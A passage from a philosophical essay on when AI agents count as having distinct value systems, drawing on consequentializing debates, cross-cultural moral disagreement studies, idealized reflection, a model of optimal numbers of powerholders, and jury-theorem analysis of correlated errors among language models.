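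Akhlaghi also argues from the way philosophers test theories by thinking about cases. Suppose acts that maximize happiness share some other feature in every possible case, and no other acts have it. Knowing only which acts are right would not then tell us that happiness, rather than the other feature, makes them right. But if the theory includes a "because", we can consider a case and ask directly which feature makes the act right.

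Neither argument is conclusive. Akhlaghi concedes that theories with the same verdicts might be equivalent, and might seem different only because ethicists are used to treating theories as explanations. The second argument also works only if people can tell which of two features makes an act right when the two always occur together, and a skeptic would doubt that they can.

A further difficulty for agent 5 is that some philosophers think properties that necessarily go together are the same property. On this view, having three sides and having three angles are one property of a shape. If the authority necessarily commands what is best for welfare, then "commanded" and "best for welfare" are likewise two names for one property, like "water" and "H2O", and agent 5 and the founder give the same reason. Akhlaghi is unsympathetic to this view but doesn't claim to refute it.

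Even if it is correct, it is a problem for theories more than for agents, because an agent can want a thing under one description and not under another. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, though she was the same woman. In the same way, Agent 5 could revere the command and be indifferent to welfare as such.

### The charge that only the notation differs

Dreier draws a different lesson from the rewriting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible world are notational variants, like "100 degrees Celsius" and "212 degrees Fahrenheit". In his view, theories should be compared by their active ingredients, meaning the features that make an act right, and not by our labels for those features. Agent 6 and its counterpart both respond to the fact that the broken promise would be their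 own. One calls this a reason not to act and the other calls it a bad feature of the outcome. Dreier thinks our ordinary idea of a good outcome has too little content for this to be a real disagreement.

Brown's paper gives some support to both sides. He points out that constructing a consequentialist counterpart to a theory doesn't show that the original theory was consequentialist, just as building a blue replica of a red house doesn't paint the original blue. He then lets consequentializers avoid this objection by defining "the good" as whatever ought to be maximized. The original theory and its counterpart then can't differ about what is good, but only because of this definition.

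An example from Frank Jackson suggests that "ranks highest" and "ought to be done" mean different things. In it, wonderful things will happen if a man raises both arms, dreadful things if he raises only the left, and nothing much if he raises neither. He could raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he won't raise the right. Two philosophers can agree about how good each outcome is and still disagree about whether he ought to raise his left arm. One says yes, because raising it is part of the best thing he could do, and the other says no, because the result would be dreadful.

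Critics also object that the counterpart gets the order of explanation backwards. W. D. Ross held that if broken promises are bad, it is because breaking a promise is wrong, whereas on the counterpart's view, breaking a promise is wrong because the outcome ranks low. Christopher Howard makes a similar point with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural reason to refuse is that the sixth person is not a mere means to saving the others. Howard thinks a ranking of outcomes replaces this reason with a self-indulgent wish not to be the one who kills.

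Consequentializers can reply that the ranking may rest on respect for the victim. That is a fair defense of consequentialism, but it undermines the claim that only the notation differs. One counterpart could rank its own broken promises last out of respect for the people it made them to, and another because it wants to be blameless. The two would have the same ranking and verdicts, but most people would still say they care about different things.

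Dreier's charge is therefore most plausible for agent 6 and a counterpart that respects promisees, since they differ in little except vocabulary. It is much less plausible for agent 5 and the founder, because a command and a child's suffering don't seem to be the same ingredient under different names.

### Reasons as predictions

Someone who thinks only verdicts matter can still want to know an agent's reasons, because reasons help to predict verdicts. A host who had only watched Sen's guest choose from three pieces of cake and then from two would not know which piece she would take from four, but could work it out after learning that she avoids looking greedy.

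Knowing agents' reasons also helps us predict their choices when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own duty-based theory so that he can apply the mathematics of decision-making under risk. The result depends on how he extends the ranking to uncertain outcomes. Suppose agent 6 could save ten people by taking a detour that carries a one-in-a-million chance of returning the boat late. A counterpart that gives strict priority to avoiding any chance of a broken promise will refuse. Agent 6 might accept if it keeps promises out of respect for the people who rely on them, since the owner could hardly complain about so small a risk. The two agents agreed in every case where the outcomes were known, but we can use their reasons to predict where they are likely to disagree.

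Agents who agree for different reasons can also come to disagree when they learn something new. The encyclopedia describes a believer who thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being good, wills the greatest happiness. If she became convinced that God was not good and willed the torture of children, she would have to accept that torturing them was right, but a utilitarian wouldn't. Agent 5 would be in a similar position if its authority commanded a famine. If it stopped believing in the authority, it would have no reason to promote welfare, while the founder would still promote it.

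Arguments can have the same effect. Suppose a philosopher persuades both agent 6 and its counterpart that nobody can wrong the dead. If agent 6 keeps promises because it owes this to the people it promised, it may stop keeping promises to dead people. A counterpart that simply ranks its own broken promises last would have no reason to stop.

These are good reasons to ask agents why they choose as they do. But in each example the difference in reasons eventually leads to a different choice, so comparing verdicts over a wide enough range of situations, including a world without the authority, would also reveal it. What an agent would do after hearing an argument is less clearly part of its present value system, since the argument might change its values instead of revealing them. A defender of the verdict view could still compare what two agents would choose after every possible sequence of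 news and arguments. Comparing verdicts and comparing reasons would then almost always give the same result. Asking for reasons would mainly be a shortcut, and a risky one, because agents can be wrong about why they act.

### What verdicts leave out

The tests still give different results for agents who always act the same way but for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) distinguishes doing the right thing from doing it for the right reasons, which gives the act moral worth. Suppose two people visit a hospital patient, one out of affection and the other because a rule requires it. They bring the same flowers and stay equally long. The patient would probably care why each one came, and the two visitors are leading different kinds of lives.

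The same is true of respect and blame. If agent 6 returned the boat late through carelessness, it would think it had wronged the owner, whereas a counterpart concerned with clean hands would think it had spoiled its own record. Both might make the same apology and pay the same compensation, and the verdict view can compare those acts. But the owner would have grounds to resent the counterpart's attitude even if its conduct was perfect.

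Differences in reasons alone add variety but do not protect against moral error. An agent that reached the founder's verdicts would make the founder's mistakes, whatever its reasons.

A test based only on reasons would also be easy to pass, because the rewriting works in every direction. For instance, we can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by saying that acts are right because they respect humanity, and that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes happiness. The founder could give each of its thousand agents a different justification of this kind. By this test, the agents would have a thousand value systems, even though they would all vote the same way every time.

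### Agent 5

Whether agent 5 has the founder's value system depends on whether it would still care about promoting welfare if it lost its faith. If it wouldn't, it has a different value system on both tests. If it would, it is probably mistaken about its own motives when it talks of obedience, and it may well share the founder's values.

Agent 5 is hard to classify if its authority exists necessarily and necessarily commands the greatest welfare. An inspector can still ask what agent 5 would do if, impossibly, the authority commanded a famine, just as a mathematician can ask what would follow if there were a largest prime. If agent 5 answers that it would obey, its reason for acting differs from the founder's, even though the two would act the same way in every possible situation. Agent 5 then has its own value system on the reasons view but shares the founder's on the verdict view.

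## Differences that survive better information and reflection

Comparisons of verdicts and of reasons both use agents' current views, including any mistakes. Under another test, a disagreement counts only if it is fundamental, meaning it would remain after both sides corrected their factual errors, cleared up their confusions and stopped favoring their own interests. By this test, two agents who vote against each other today still share a value system if better information would lead them to agree.

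### Why count only fundamental disagreement

Suppose the founder makes a thousand copies of itself and tells each a different lie about which animals feel pain. One comes to believe that pigs feel nothing, another that only birds suffer. The copies vote differently on every farming law, though each sincerely says it is voting for the greatest welfare. When somebody shows them the evidence, they all vote the same way. It seems more natural to say that the copies shared one value system throughout than that they had a thousand, because they differed only in their beliefs about which animals feel pain.

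An inspector who compares verdicts can deal with this case by stating all the relevant facts in her descriptions. Confusion and partiality are harder to remove. A man may think it monstrous to eat dogs and fine to eat pigs, then change his mind when a friend asks him what the difference is. A landlord and a tenant may argue about rent control on principle, though each would switch sides if they swapped places. These people have made mistakes by their own standards, and it seems unfair to treat those mistakes as their values. Plurality that rests on mistakes also lasts only until someone points them out.

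Better information and reflection can reveal disagreement as well as resolve it. Two voters may both support the death penalty, one because she thinks it deters murder and the other because he thinks murderers deserve it. If they learned that it doesn't deter murder, she would stop supporting it but he would not.

Philosophers developed this method in a debate about moral realism, which is roughly the view that moral questions have objectively correct answers. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that radical differences between moral codes make realism hard to believe. Many realists answer that most moral disagreement comes from limits in the people who disagree or in their circumstances, and would fade in ideal conditions. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call such answers defusing explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy,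 which one society may accept and another condemn because they apply the same basic principle in different conditions. Someone who only wants to count value systems can leave realism open, but she still has to check whether disagreements have explanations of this kind.

### Brandt and the Hopi

Anthropologists had described many unfamiliar moral codes, but they rarely recorded how far people's moral views depended on their religious or other factual beliefs. To investigate this himself, the American philosopher Richard Brandt spent time as an observer among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*. He published a study of their ethics in 1954.

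The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes Brandt's best-known case. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Many white Americans would have objected, so Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference. If his informants had thought that animals feel no pain, or that animals who suffer are rewarded in an afterlife, the two groups might have shared their values and differed only about the facts. His informants believed neither. Brandt found no other plausible factual explanation and concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude".

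Brandt argues by elimination, so a belief that he never thought to ask about could still account for the difference. But he did much more than note that two groups behave differently, and an inspector could follow the same procedure with any two agents who can answer questions.

### Whether both sides are judging the same act

Michele Moody-Adams objects that such a procedure cannot establish what Brandt wanted. She borrows from Gestalt psychology the idea of situational meaning, which holds that an act or remark has a meaning specific to its cultural setting. What looks to a visitor like a child tormenting a bird may mean something different to the child's neighbors. The visitor and the neighbors would then be judging different acts, and they might agree if they could ever discuss the same one. Moody-Adams thinks that no one who claims to have found an intractable disagreement between cultures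 can overcome this difficulty.

Doris and his colleagues reply in their encyclopedia entry that patient observation and interviews can justify confidence about what people value. They add that if Moody-Adams were right, realists would be no better off, because nobody could use evidence from other cultures to show that people basically agree. This second point is fair in the debate about realism, but it doesn't help an inspector, who still couldn't count value systems if Moody-Adams were right, so she has to rely on the point about interviews.

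An interviewer can describe an act piece by piece until both sides accept the description. In the Hopi case, she might say that the bird feels pain, and that the child knows this and keeps playing only for fun. If both sides agree to this and still give different verdicts, a hidden difference in meaning becomes a less likely explanation. Words like "cruel" and "insult" make this harder because they both describe and evaluate an act. Two people who disagree about whether a remark was an insult may disagree about what the speaker meant, about what people deserve, or about both.

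### Insults in a corridor

Comparing groups that share a language and a country can reduce these problems. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen compared white men from the American North and South. Many early settlers of the South came from herding regions of Britain. Herds are easier to steal than land, so where the law is weak, a herder benefits from a reputation for answering any slight with violence. Nisbett and Cohen think the settlers' descendants kept this culture of honor long after most had given up herding.

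*Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* describes a study in which Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant. In some letters, the applicant had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the others, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies they assessed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones, but the two regions treated the thief alike. One southern employer wrote that anyone could have ended up in the applicant's situation.

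*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* reports three laboratory experiments that Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues ran with 83, 173 and 148 white male students at the University of Michigan. A student counted as southern if he had lived in the South for at least six years. The experimenters sent each student down a narrow corridor, where a man working for them bumped into some students and called them an "asshole". The other students walked through undisturbed.

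After the walk, students in one experiment finished a story in which a man tries to kiss somebody else's fiancée. Students in another gave saliva samples before and after the walk. In the last, a man who didn't know which region the students came from shook hands with them and rated how domineering they seemed.

| Result | Southern, insulted | Southern, not insulted | Northern, insulted | Northern, not insulted |
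|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with injury or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Rating for domineering manner | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.35 |

The largest effect on behavior appeared in a game of "chicken". A man who was 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 250 pounds walked straight at the student in a corridor with room for only one of them. Southerners who had not been insulted gave way at an average distance of 108 inches, and insulted southerners at 37 inches. The insult made little difference to northerners.

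Other measures showed no such pattern. Insulted southerners did not see more anger in photographs of faces, complete more word fragments with hostile words, or volunteer for stronger electric shocks. Cohen and colleagues also expected insults to have stronger effects in front of witnesses, but for the most part the effects were no stronger.

### What the insults show about values

Doris and Plakias argue that the difference between North and South is probably fundamental. Of the defusing explanations, partiality is unlikely because southerners gain nothing economically from being quick to fight, and the employers' letters suggest that they would extend the same understanding to a stranger. Factual error is also unlikely, since both groups would presumably agree that the man in the bar had slept with the applicant's fiancée and that the word in the corridor was an insult. A critic who blamed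 irrationality would need evidence of some mental impairment beyond the southern views about honor themselves. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, quotes their conclusion that the research is "one potent counterexample" to the idea that most moral disagreement would disappear in ideal conditions.

Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, doubt that the two groups disagree about whether violence is permissible. The groups may differ only in how readily they forgive it or how strongly they disapprove. The distinction matters less for counting value systems than for the debate about realism, since a value system includes the weight an agent gives to each thing it values. Two people who both condemn violence and care about honor have different value systems if they weigh the two differently.

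A more serious weakness of the laboratory results is that they measure reactions, not moral judgments. Among students who had not been insulted, 55 percent of northerners ended the story with violence, compared with 20 percent of southerners. If the endings showed what the students approved of, northerners would have had the stronger code of honor until southerners were insulted. A rise in cortisol is even weaker evidence of what a person thinks is right.

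One result also points to a difference in factual belief. Southerners insulted in front of a witness thought the witness now saw them as less manly. Insulted northerners did not, and neither group lowered its opinion of itself. A southerner may therefore stand his ground because he expects to lose other people's respect, and a northerner with the same expectation might do the same. The letters are better evidence of a difference in values, because an employer who forgives a stranger has no reputation at stake.

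Doris and Plakias give another example, in which researchers did check whether the groups agreed about the facts. In unpublished work, Kaiping Peng and colleagues asked Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent to read about a town where a murder would lead to deadly ethnic riots unless the authorities punished someone at once. The authorities did not know who the murderer was, so they framed an innocent man. The Americans tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers about whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

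Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople, which suggests that they too cared about the innocent man. Both groups may value individual liberty and social harmony but disagree about how to trade one for the other, which he thinks is less troubling for realists. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, criticizes realists who dismiss disagreements because the parties agree about moral values. For an inspector, a stable difference in how two groups trade liberty for harmony is a difference in value systems, even if both groups would list the same goods.

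Other studies compare the general rules people use in moral judgment rather than their views on one disputed practice, so the differences they find are good candidates for fundamental disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge causing harm to be worse than letting the same harm happen, while urban Mayan people nearby and Western internet users judged it substantially worse. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues found that in some of the ten societies they studied, including both Western ones, people judged intentional acts very differently from accidents, while in others intention made little or no difference.

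### Judgments before reflection

Fitzpatrick thinks that the honor studies and the study of the framed man share a limitation. He relies on a model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which children absorb their community's norms unconsciously and later apply them quickly and with strong feeling. This would explain why people can be certain that an act is wrong but unable to say why. They can overrule such reactions by conscious reasoning, but seldom do.

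Many realists think people should investigate morality by reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed. A person begins with the moral judgments she holds calmly and steadily. She looks for principles that would explain them, and when a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she is less committed to. She then compares the result with her scientific and philosophical beliefs and with rival moral theories. Fitzpatrick argues that the employers and students in these studies were reporting the judgments with which this process begins, so their answers are little evidence of where it would end.

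Few people have ever carried through the process of reflecting on their values with better information, so there is little evidence either that their differences would survive it or that it would bring them together. Leiter suggests looking at professional philosophers, who come closer than most people to ideal conditions and still disagree about the foundations of ethics. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on philosophers reaching agreement, because people have pursued moral questions without religious constraints for only a short time.

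It is also unclear what conditions are ideal for reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think emotion distorts moral judgment, while others think it can help people to know what matters. Suppose an inspector wants to know what a proud southerner would think after ideal reflection. Much of his code of honor may depend on his anger at insults, so the answer may change if she discounts that anger. She would have to decide how far to trust anger before she could count his values, and he might reasonably say that she had used her own values to decide.

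### Whether reflection leads to one view

Idealization means asking what an agent would value if it had true beliefs, clear reasoning and time to reflect. If idealization led every agent to the same view, the current variety of value systems would be a stage on the way to that view. But if the result depended on where each agent started and which considerations it encountered first, the variety could persist or even grow.

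The case for convergence is clearest for factual beliefs. Suppose the founder is 90 percent sure that fish feel pain and agent 4 is only 10 percent sure. Both then read about experimental results that are 1,000 times likelier if fish do feel pain. Each should multiply its odds by 1,000, which raises the founder's from 9:1 to 9,000:1 and agent 4's from 1:9 to about 111:1. Both are now more than 99 percent sure, so their starting points hardly matter. Richard Boyd, a realist, thinks that agreement on nonmoral issues would end almost all ordinary moral disputes. Similarities between cultures, such as the striking ones John Mikhail has documented in norms about physical assault, also suggest that people start from some common ground.

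Reflective equilibrium can lead agents with nearly the same values to disagree more. Imagine two near-copies who believe that one should always maximize welfare, but who also feel that the authorities should not frame an innocent man, even when this would maximize welfare. Both realize they can't keep both views. One is slightly more committed to the principle, so it gives up the judgment and approaches the next hard case with more faith in the principle. The other is slightly more committed to the judgment, so it gives up the principle and looks for a theory of rights. After many such steps they may disagree about nearly everything, though neither has broken a rule of the method. Even exact copies might diverge in this way if they met the hard cases in a different order.

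A believer in convergence can answer that the full method requires comparing rival theories, so each near-copy would eventually study the other's view and might change its mind. This should make the outcome depend less on the order in which each happened to consider things. But each would judge both theories against its current beliefs, so each could still find that its own theory fits better.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject designing AI systems on the assumption that rational agents who talked for long enough in ideal conditions would settle on a single ethics. They doubt this assumption, which they call the axiom of rational convergence, and think people can do without it. In their view, persistent disagreement is normal, and societies make progress by finding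 arrangements that let people with different norms live together.

Much of their case concerns how real societies work, so someone who expects convergence under ideal conditions could accept that part. Nobody has observed ideal reflection. But they do show that a plan is a gamble if it works only when everyone eventually agrees.

Even if moral realism is true, people could fail to find the moral truth and so continue to disagree. Some realists deny that their view implies convergence at all. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that an antirealist can replace the realist's idea of the correct moral view with the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. That definition doesn't guarantee that her neighbor would end up with the same preferences. It seems reasonable to expect better information to remove many disagreements like agent 4's, but to be much less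 confident that it will remove disagreements over how to weigh liberty against harmony.

### Plurality on one side of reflection only

Even if a population that holds many value systems today would agree after a thousand years of thought, some reasons for wanting plurality still apply. People bargain over what they want now, and they are owed fairness as they are, whatever they might come to believe. If the population hasn't yet reached the right answer, it may also need people who argue from different positions to help find it. MacAskill hopes for a society that is not committed to any particular vision of the future, in which many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after reflection. Someone could want such a society even if they expected everyone in it to agree eventually.

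In the opposite case, a thousand copies share all their values today but would drift far apart if they had time to think. The founder could truthfully say that it had made many value systems possible, but not that it had already created them. Even the weaker claim would depend on whether the copies would get the time, freedom and varied experience to diverge. Small differences that emerged could matter greatly if powerful agents pursued them to extremes.

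Correcting an agent's factual beliefs is different from imagining its views after long reflection. If agent 4 learns that fish feel pain and starts paying for quick deaths, the inspector has found out what it valued all along. But if a near-copy of the founder reads philosophy for a century and ends up defending rights, its values have probably changed. An inspector who wants to know how many value systems exist now should correct for false beliefs, plain confusions and bias, and treat any further changes as a forecast of the agents' future values.

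### Agents 4, 3 and 6

On this test, as on the verdict view, agent 4 shares the founder's value system, and the inspector doesn't need to know whether fish feel pain. She should still check, as Brandt did, that the belief about fish actually explains the disagreement. If agent 4 accepted all the evidence about the nerves and behavior of fish but said that none of it amounted to pain worth caring about, the dispute would no longer be only about facts.

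Agent 3, which gives 5 percent extra weight to the worse off, makes no factual mistake that the founder could correct. It gives the extra weight to anyone who is badly off, including strangers, so it isn't favoring itself. Its disagreement with the founder is fundamental but very small. Reflection might remove the disagreement, if agent 3 found no reason to choose 5 percent over 4 or 10 and gave up the extra weight. Reflection might also make the disagreement larger, if agent 3 decided that whatever makes the worse off matter more should make them matter much more.

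Agent 6 returns the boat by noon even though it knows that ten people will die if it does. It isn't partial in the relevant sense, because it thinks that everyone should keep their own promises whatever the consequences. If the founder calls it irrational to refuse to break one promise to prevent five others from being broken, but can't point to any error besides the refusal itself, the founder is only restating the disagreement. A northerner would make the same mistake by citing a southerner's views about honor as proof that the southerner can't reason.

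## Plurality as the ability to disagree independently

Comparing what agents value, now or after reflection, leaves out how they acquired their values and whether they can act on them. Both matter to someone who wants plurality for its benefits, such as catching errors, improving people's reflection or raising the chance that somebody is right.

Imagine two councils of ten, where each member of the first has the same values as one member of the second. The members of the first grew up apart, reached their views separately and hold their seats for life. One woman chose the values of everyone on the second. If she had overlooked some moral consideration, probably nobody on her council would care about it, so its match with the first council is luck. She can also dismiss any member before a vote and replace those who object to her plans. The two councils would do equally well on any test of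 what their members value, but most people would trust the first one more.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes how researchers disagreed for decades about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most of the field stopped looking. A few researchers kept investigating bacteria and turned out to be right. If everyone had trusted that study equally, millions of people might still have a treatable disease.

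That example is about hypotheses, but something similar may be true of values. According to *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Bailey and Nguyen think society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be advances, like that of the first abolitionists.

### Forethought's model

Forethought's 2026 model of moral diversity estimates how many people should hold power if the future is to go nearly as well as possible. It imagines an auction of the resources of space after a rapid surge in AI capability. The bidders are of three types:

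- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. The model assumes that their values are the correct ones.
- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as untouched wilderness or copies of themselves.
- Easygoers want a pleasant Milky Way and care little about anything farther away.

Easygoers drive up prices nearby, while bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap, distant galaxies. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals have equal resources on average, the future has B/(R + B) of its possible value.

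Suppose a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals. A small group of powerholders will probably include neither, so each additional powerholder is another chance of getting a bodhisattva. Once there are enough powerholders to expect at least one bodhisattva or rival, the bodhisattvas' average share levels off at p/(p + q), and adding more powerholders only makes the result less variable.

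Forethought estimates p by multiplying three guesses: 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 percent of those reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 percent of those start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. If rivals are as common as bodhisattvas to within a factor of a thousand, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same value until there are 100,000 to a million of them.

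If more than a tenth of people are rivals, a handful of bodhisattvas can't achieve much. The rivals might still agree to fund something they all value a little, which Forethought calls a moral public good. Suppose each person values a unit of the public good at m and a unit of whatever they want most at 1. If N people each contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gets mN, so the deal is worthwhile only when N is at least 1/m. If m is 0.001, that takes a thousand people. Forethought thinks m could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and one in a million, so this benefit also increases with the number of powerholders, up to about a million. It requires people with different private aims and a weak shared one, but they needn't have acquired those aims independently.

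Reflection needs far fewer people. Most of the gain from having equals who argue back comes from moving from one powerholder to between 10 and 100. Having champions of rare values is a separate benefit, which keeps growing up to about 10,000 powerholders. A champion might use AI labor to develop the best version of an unusual moral view and then persuade others of it. The benefit stops there because a single "superreflector", who tells AI systems to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones, would make champions unnecessary. Perhaps 1 person in 10 to 1 in 10,000 would be a superreflector.

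The model also has a fourth type, destroyers, who reduce the value of everything to zero. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. When it adds them to the auction, increasing the number of powerholders helps only up to about 10,000. Forethought gives this result less weight because it doubts that one actor could destroy so much without others noticing and intervening.

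Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. It admits that this range depends heavily on its guesses, and that the best number is probably higher, partly because the model leaves out fairness and the bad ways in which small groups come to power.

### Ten thousand draws or one

The estimate depends on the assumption that powerholders differ from each other as much as two random living people do, which Forethought calls a major limitation. The effect of dropping this assumption is easy to calculate.

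Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has the right values. The chance that 10,000 independently chosen people include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent. If a founder instead picks one person at random and makes 10,000 copies of them, the chance is 0.01 percent, because only one person was chosen.

In the table, rivals are also 1 in 10,000. The last column is the average of B/(R + B), counting a future with neither type as worth zero.

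| Independent draws | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Average share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

A population of 10,000 made up of 100 copies each of 100 people belongs in the second row, because only the number of draws matters.

A population of 10,000 has one bodhisattva on average, whether or not its members are copies of one another. But the copied population has 10,000 bodhisattvas once in 10,000 tries and none the rest of the time. When it does have them, 9,999 are unnecessary, because a single bodhisattva without rivals would get every distant galaxy.

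The same calculation applies to destroyers. If 1 person in 10,000 is a destroyer, 10,000 independent draws will include at least one about 63 percent of the time, while 10,000 copies of one randomly drawn person will include one only 0.01 percent of the time. Someone who fears the worst agent more than she hopes for the best one might therefore prefer the copies. Independent draws also help only if the right values occur somewhere in the pool, so more draws won't help a founder choosing among designs that all lack them.

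### Voters who share a blind spot

One bodhisattva among 10,000 powerholders can do a lot of good in the auction because she spends her own resources and needs nobody's permission, but she would lose a vote. The classic argument for having many voters is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for voters who choose between two options, vote independently, and each have the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under these conditions, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

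If eleven judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. With 101 judges, the majority is almost never wrong.

Now suppose the judges all learned from the same textbook, which is misleading about one case in five. Each judge has a 30 percent chance of being right about a misleading case and an 80 percent chance of being right about any other. Each is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but the majority of eleven is right only about 81 percent of the time. Adding judges doesn't help, because a very large group would be right about every ordinary case and wrong about every misleading one, so it would be right 80 percent of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group with a shared influence grows, the probability that its majority is wrong approaches the proportion of cases in which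 each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

Statisticians summarize this loss by asking how many independent voters a group is worth:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two voters always err together. In the textbook example ρ is about 0.19, so eleven judges are equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that number above 5.3. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

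Shared influences are normal. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in arguably every courtroom see the same body of evidence, which violates Condorcet's assumption of independence. A key witness who lies, for example, can mislead all of them. Removing shared influences can also make people worse judges. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, find a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. A good textbook makes its readers more accurate but also more alike in their judgments, while someone who decides by tossing a coin is fully independent but no more accurate than chance.

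### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, using answers from over 350 models to questions with known answers. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or if both were accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

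Kim and colleagues also showed how this could affect job applicants. If twenty firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When the team instead had each firm rank real résumés with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none.

Later measurements mostly agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was correct 72 percent of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual error patterns would have produced a correct majority about 94 percent of the time. Variation in question difficulty explained only a small part of this gap. Kohli estimates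 that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar sets of questions, so people's errors are also correlated, though less than the models' errors are. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

More capable models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers to a prompt was better. Ten judges built from small, openly available models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, each judged 91 to 93 percent of the pairs correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. That figure is uncertain because the models made few errors in 400 pairs (the 95 percent interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68). All three were wrong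 together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been independent. Adding five small models to a group of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independence didn't guarantee better answers, since the majority of the three leading models was right more often than the majority of all eleven.

A similar problem appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models on 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The method probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have a correlation of 1 even if they worked independently. The human figure also comes from different questions.

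Some pairs of models do look independent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of eight models across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Yet a Claude model and a Gemini model were the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60. Independence on one kind of task therefore appears to be poor evidence of independence on another.

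A group can also choose the wrong answer when some of its members have the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. When several models were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong option, so the correct minority looked mistaken. Advocates of rare values may face the same problem, since a population can outvote a member who has a crucial moral insight.

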